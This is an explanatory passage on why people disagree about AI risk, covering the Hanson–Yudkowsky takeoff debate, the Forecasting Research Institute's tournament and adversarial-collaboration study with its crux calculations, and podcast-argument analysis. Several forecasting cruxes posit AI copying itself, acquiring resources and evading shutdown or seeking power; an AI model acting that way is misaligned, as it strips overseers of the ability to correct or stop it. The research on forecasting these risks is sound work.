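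Progress also looks different on different measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned that loss leaves out everything a model gains from that later training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four capability measures, which came from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

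The acceleration is evidence against the view that AI would do little for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The acceleration is much weaker evidence for choosing between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson's growth model had machines speeding up the whole economy, and Yudkowsky had AIs improving themselves, so both would have expected some acceleration by this stage.

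To tell Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's, we would need to know whether the speed-up feeds on itself and whether it stays in one company. A single doubling could be the start of a runaway process or a one-off benefit from better tools. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration within a year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up, and the lead has passed between them. So far that looks more like Hanson's global takeoff, though with very few participants.

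### Claims about a threshold nobody has crossed

Yudkowsky's main claims concern what happens after an AI can do all the work of improving itself. Hanson likewise expects the economy to start doubling every month only once machines can replace most workers. As of December 2026, people still direct research at the leading companies, so nobody has observed whether a self-improving AI would make its gains within weeks, whether a small lead would grow, or whether one decisive technology could defeat a much larger world. The evidence so far bears on the premises about copying, computing power and generality. For this reason, one reader of the retrospective wanted to postpone judgement on most of its questions, but gave Yudkowsky the advantage on general systems and Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power and large investments.

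The two men's stated views have not converged. According to the retrospective, by 2023 Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. But readers objected that the men mean different things by doom. One recalled Hanson giving about a 30% chance that humans would go extinct within a year of human-level AI. Another said that Hanson expects machines to replace humanity in the long run and doesn't consider this a disaster. Hanson's 1% estimate in 2008 was for a sudden local takeoff, not doom or extinction, so these figures don't show whether he has changed his mind about takeoff.

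Two other groups with opposed forecasts have been clearer about where their disagreement begins. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do everything people can, and that it would stop being one if that happened soon. They also expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks before long, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that governments should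 watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

The statement helps explain why the two groups struggle to test their views against each other. They expect many of the same things before strong AGI, so most of what happens before then will be about equally likely on either view. Mowshowitz reckoned that METR's findings put AI research several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which supports that scenario. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept faster progress inside the laboratories without giving up their main claim, which is about how long everyone else will take to use the results.

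## Structured studies of disagreement about AI risk

Researchers have recruited people who disagree about AI risk, had them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their forecasts along the way. They wanted to find out how far a new fact would change each side's views, which a joint statement of what the two sides agree on cannot show. Everyone had to give a probability for the same carefully defined event, which Hanson and Yudkowsky never did.

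### Opponents who design the test together

An *adversarial collaboration* is a study that people on opposing sides design together to test or explain their disagreement. According to Wikipedia's *Adversarial collaboration*, Daniel Kahneman recommended the method for reducing the effect of researchers' biases and motives on their reasoning. The two sides agree on a design that neither considers biased, so neither can easily blame the method afterwards. A neutral moderator can help, and the two sides may publish the findings jointly. Many versions require each side to describe the other's view fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

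Such projects rarely end with one side giving in. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried the method said someone's beliefs had changed. About 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they now knew when each side's intuition holds.

Kahneman's method works best when an experiment can decide between two views, but no experiment can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Forecasting tournaments also have trouble with such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Researchers have therefore relied on long arguments between the two sides and on related questions that will have answers sooner.

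### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. The experts included AI researchers and people who study synthetic biology or existential risk in general.

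In the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, discussed them again in mixed teams, and reconsidered them after reading another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

In the table, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, and the figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

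| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every threat, but the gap was widest for AI. The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was almost six times the superforecasters', while their probability of a catastrophe from any cause was only about twice as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

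Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too short to absorb them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another wrote that their team's comments and chat messages had dwindled over the months. If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time, better-chosen experts and a single topic should have come closer to agreement.

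### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
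|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favors the experts by a factor of between two and four. The results are far from independent, because the surprising speed at which language models improved probably explains all of them. If they were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the figure Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky.

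The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, so their success is weak evidence about how to forecast a sudden break.

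FRI found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their concern about existential risk. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. The next set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

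### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

FRI designed its follow-up study partly to answer the tournament's critics. The study ran in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in December 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues picked eleven "skeptics" from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. These were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and many were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

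The researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the camps is not evidence about opinion in general. They also chose superforecasters for one side and AI specialists for the other, which makes it hard to separate a difference in views from a difference in training.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum threads became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside specialists in three sessions. The median skeptic spent 80 hours, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

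The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

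Measured in odds, the gap between the medians fell from a factor of about 333 to about 208. By comparison, Hanson's 1% and the 10% he attributed to Yudkowsky differed by a factor of only eleven. The small convergence between the medians owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a point about the evidence, which was how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose.

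The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two camps had not engaged with each other enough or did not understand each other's arguments. At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. The concerned camp knew the skeptics thought that extinction would take many unlikely steps and that killing everyone would be hard. The skeptics knew the concerned camp feared rapid progress, careless competition and AIs that seek power as a means to other goals.

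This is good evidence that the participants had at least learned each other's main points, and it makes Alexander's explanation less likely. The researchers did the comparison themselves, which is a weaker test than letting opponents judge each other's summaries. Some participants still complained that the other camp misunderstood them. The skeptics also named caution about a terrible outcome, even an improbable one, as an argument for concern, which the concerned camp seldom did.

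### How much an answer would move one person

The second explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, the researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then forecast 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each. They also spent about an hour on each of four questions, including fuller versions of some of the 33. The researchers used the forecasts to calculate which questions mattered, whereas CFAR's double crux method relies on two people sensing this for themselves.

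Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. Each participant gave a probability for U, a probability for C, and a probability for U if C happens. These three numbers fix the fourth, the probability of U if C does not happen, because the two possible forecasts must average out to the present one:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

The *value of information* of a question is how much its answer would change a person's forecast, on average. To calculate it, one first needs a measure of the change from an old probability p to a new one q:

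D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is zero if the forecast stays put and grows as it moves away. The value of information weights the two possible changes by how likely each is:

P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Eve, a skeptic in the study, was asked whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her numbers appear in *adversarial-collab*, the data published by the Forecasting Research Institute. Alice, an invented example from the study, was asked whether AI would copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030.

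| | Eve | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 3% | 20% |
| Chance that the event happens | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 3% | 28% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 3% | 15.7% |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.0045 |

Eve would stay at 3% whatever happened, so the question doesn't help find out what would change her mind. She thinks such attacks have no bearing on whether AI destroys humanity, though she may still consider them harmful or likely. Alice would change her estimate either way. Using base-10 logarithms, her two changes have values of 0.0080 and 0.0027, and their average, weighted by 35% and 65%, is 0.0045.

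That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers compared it with the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which would be 0.217 for Alice. Her question provides about 2% of that value, which put it among the better questions for the concerned camp.

The measure also shows why consistent skeptics can look stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A skeptic can therefore believe that certain events would be alarming and still reasonably expect to hold almost the same view in 2030.

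### How much an answer would narrow the gap

The answer to a question can change two people's views a lot without bringing them closer together. A question's *value of discrimination* is how much its answer would reduce their disagreement, on average. It is positive for a *convergent* crux and negative for a *divergent* one, which would increase their disagreement.

The best convergent crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (called ARC Evals at the time of the study) or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. This was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next best question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

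Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned, were the median pair on this question.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two future gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, which is one point, or about 4.5%, less than the present gap. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

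If evaluators found these abilities, both Blake and Yael would become more worried, but Yael would move much further, so the gap between them would widen. It would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing, mainly because Yael would become less worried.

The calculation also depends on whose probability for the finding one uses. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent reasoner can't expect their own forecast to move in a known direction. At Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. So the predicted convergence comes from assuming that Yael overrates the chance of the finding, which may be right but is one of the things they disagree about.

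The second-best convergent crux by the study's main measure was a hundredfold drop, within one month, in the computing power needed to match the best result on a major benchmark. Both camps saw such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, which is close to the issue Hanson and Yudkowsky debated.

### What would change each camp's mind

No single question that would be resolved by 2030 explained more than a small part of the disagreement. This fits Lewis's objection that people who differ on hard subjects seldom have one crux, but it doesn't prove him right. The researchers did not ask how people would react to several events at once, and a series of related surprises might change their views much more than any single one. The researchers may also have missed the best questions.

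The most informative question for the skeptics was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk. Each camp would take a change of mind among people like themselves as a sign of good new evidence. The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent, because the median skeptic would not change their estimate if the researchers halved theirs. If the researchers did not halve their estimates, the concerned camp would probably become slightly more worried, while the skeptics' views would stay the same.

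The participants had spent two months with capable, well-informed opponents, and most said they were satisfied with those opponents. They still did not treat the other camp's opinion as strong evidence. This resembles Elga's case of Ann and Beth, in which each discounts the other's judgement because of their earlier disagreements.

After that, the skeptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AIs that interfere in elections or seek power. The concerned camp cared more about progress on alignment and war between major powers. If most careful people agreed by 2030 that someone had solved alignment in principle, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

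Some popular topics would have very little effect on forecasts. The median person in each camp would not change their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% from 2023 to 2030, if AI became a partisan issue, or if the government required testing of AI systems before release.

Faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. The median concerned participant thought there was a 43% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by 2070, while the median skeptic put the chance at 2%. Across both camps, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some thought it would be a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would suggest that people had learned to control AI. Rapid growth could therefore settle part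 of the argument over Hanson's forecasts without settling how much danger people are in.

All these measures rely on people predicting their own reactions, which they seem to do badly. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts very little, yet several changed them substantially when policymakers began to pay attention. They also gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median forecast was 37% after about ten minutes of thought, but 17%, below their starting point, when they later had an hour to think. With only eleven people in each camp, the ranking of most questions could also be due to chance.

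### A longer horizon and a wider set of outcomes

The third explanation was that the camps expected different things in the longer run. At one participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
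|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. The camps nearly agree on the danger over the next thousand years, but the concerned camp expects it to come this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

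Most of the convergence comes from counting less extreme disasters, and the rest from the longer horizon. For extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, the two groups' median odds differ by a factor of about 208. For the broader set of outcomes by the same date, they differ by a factor of 6.5, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces this to 1.6. The skeptics thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, but they were much more willing to believe that it could do severe harm.

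Both camps thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned camp at 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

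The disagreement is largely about takeoff. The skeptics expected a long tail of jobs that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before anyone put powerful systems to use. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned camp. Hanson expected a far faster takeoff than the skeptics, so their views do not represent his, even though he and they each put the danger they were asked about below 1%.

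### Which outcome needs a chain of events

The researchers' fourth explanation was that the camps reason differently about the world in general. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories usually fail when tested against it. The concerned camp started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter.

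One concerned participant, Teshi, described how skeptics and concerned people reach such different estimates of extinction risk. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has five items, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. Each product is about 17%, so the skeptic estimates a 17% chance of extinction, while the concerned person estimates a 17% chance of survival and therefore an 83% chance of extinction.

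Both lists are sound as arithmetic, but a person has to decide which outcome will happen if nobody does anything special, and that decision depends on what AI resembles. The participants had thus reached much the same disagreement as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in November 2008, when they argued about whether the outside view or an account of causes should guide a forecast about something new. This explanation rests on the researchers' reading of the discussions, though. They did not measure participants' general outlooks or test whether those outlooks predicted their forecasts.

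### Sorting the premises of podcast arguments

Bringing opponents together is slow and expensive. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to look for the sources of disagreement in arguments people had already made in public. They had several models extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them from Lex Fridman podcast interviews, then compared optimists with pessimists, who did not need to have met.

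The first version of *Why They Disagree* sorted premises into four types:

- A definitional premise is about what a word means, such as what counts as intelligence.
- A factual premise is about how things are.
- A causal premise is about what leads to what.
- A moral premise is about what is good or right.

A September 2026 revision separated forecasts from present facts and widened the moral type to cover all value judgements. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but never stated, and about three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one such premise. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated, compared with about 9% of their facts.

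One comparison pairs Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers catastrophic risks overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and over whether many well-behaved AIs could make one system's failure recoverable. Settling the first question would also resolve four other disagreements between them.

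For existential risk as a whole, the researchers compared 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments. They counted only root disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement. The small remainder in the table consists of disagreements about definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
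| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts made up a much larger share of the disagreements between optimists and pessimists than of the premises, while claims about facts made up a much smaller share. The pattern was similar in arguments about jobs, where forecasts accounted for almost half of the root disagreements. Arguments about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure.

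The low figure for facts is not very surprising, because people often support a contested claim with facts that everyone accepts. The categories can also hide disputes about which past cases are similar enough to count, the kind of disagreement that mattered most in 2008. LeCun pointed out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replied that an extinction allows no second chance. The researchers classed this as a factual disagreement, but both men could accept the whole history of countermeasures and still differ over whether it applies to AI.

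Koçak and colleagues think their method gives onlookers much of the same information about the disagreement that FRI's participants took months to work out. Their main result agrees with FRI's, since neither study found that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different values. Two human coders also checked a sample of the extracted arguments. But podcast guests are not a representative group, and they do not say how confident they are in each premise. The method can show where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree, but without figures like Alice's 28% and 15.7%, it cannot show how much either would change his view if he turned out to be wrong.

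### AI as a helper in adversarial collaboration

Language models could also help people who are still arguing. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists over minority salience, the idea that members of a minority stand out to observers. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on both FRI studies, co-wrote the paper.

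In disputes about AI risk, AI models would be most useful in the search for cruxes. FRI's participants and moderators took two months to think of about 250 questions and had time to forecast fewer than forty. A model could suggest thousands and look for combinations that nobody had considered, while people supplied the forecasts. But two people who agree on a crux about AI in 2030 have to wait for the answer, whereas psychologists can run an experiment once they agree on its design. FRI also estimated that even its best question would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement.
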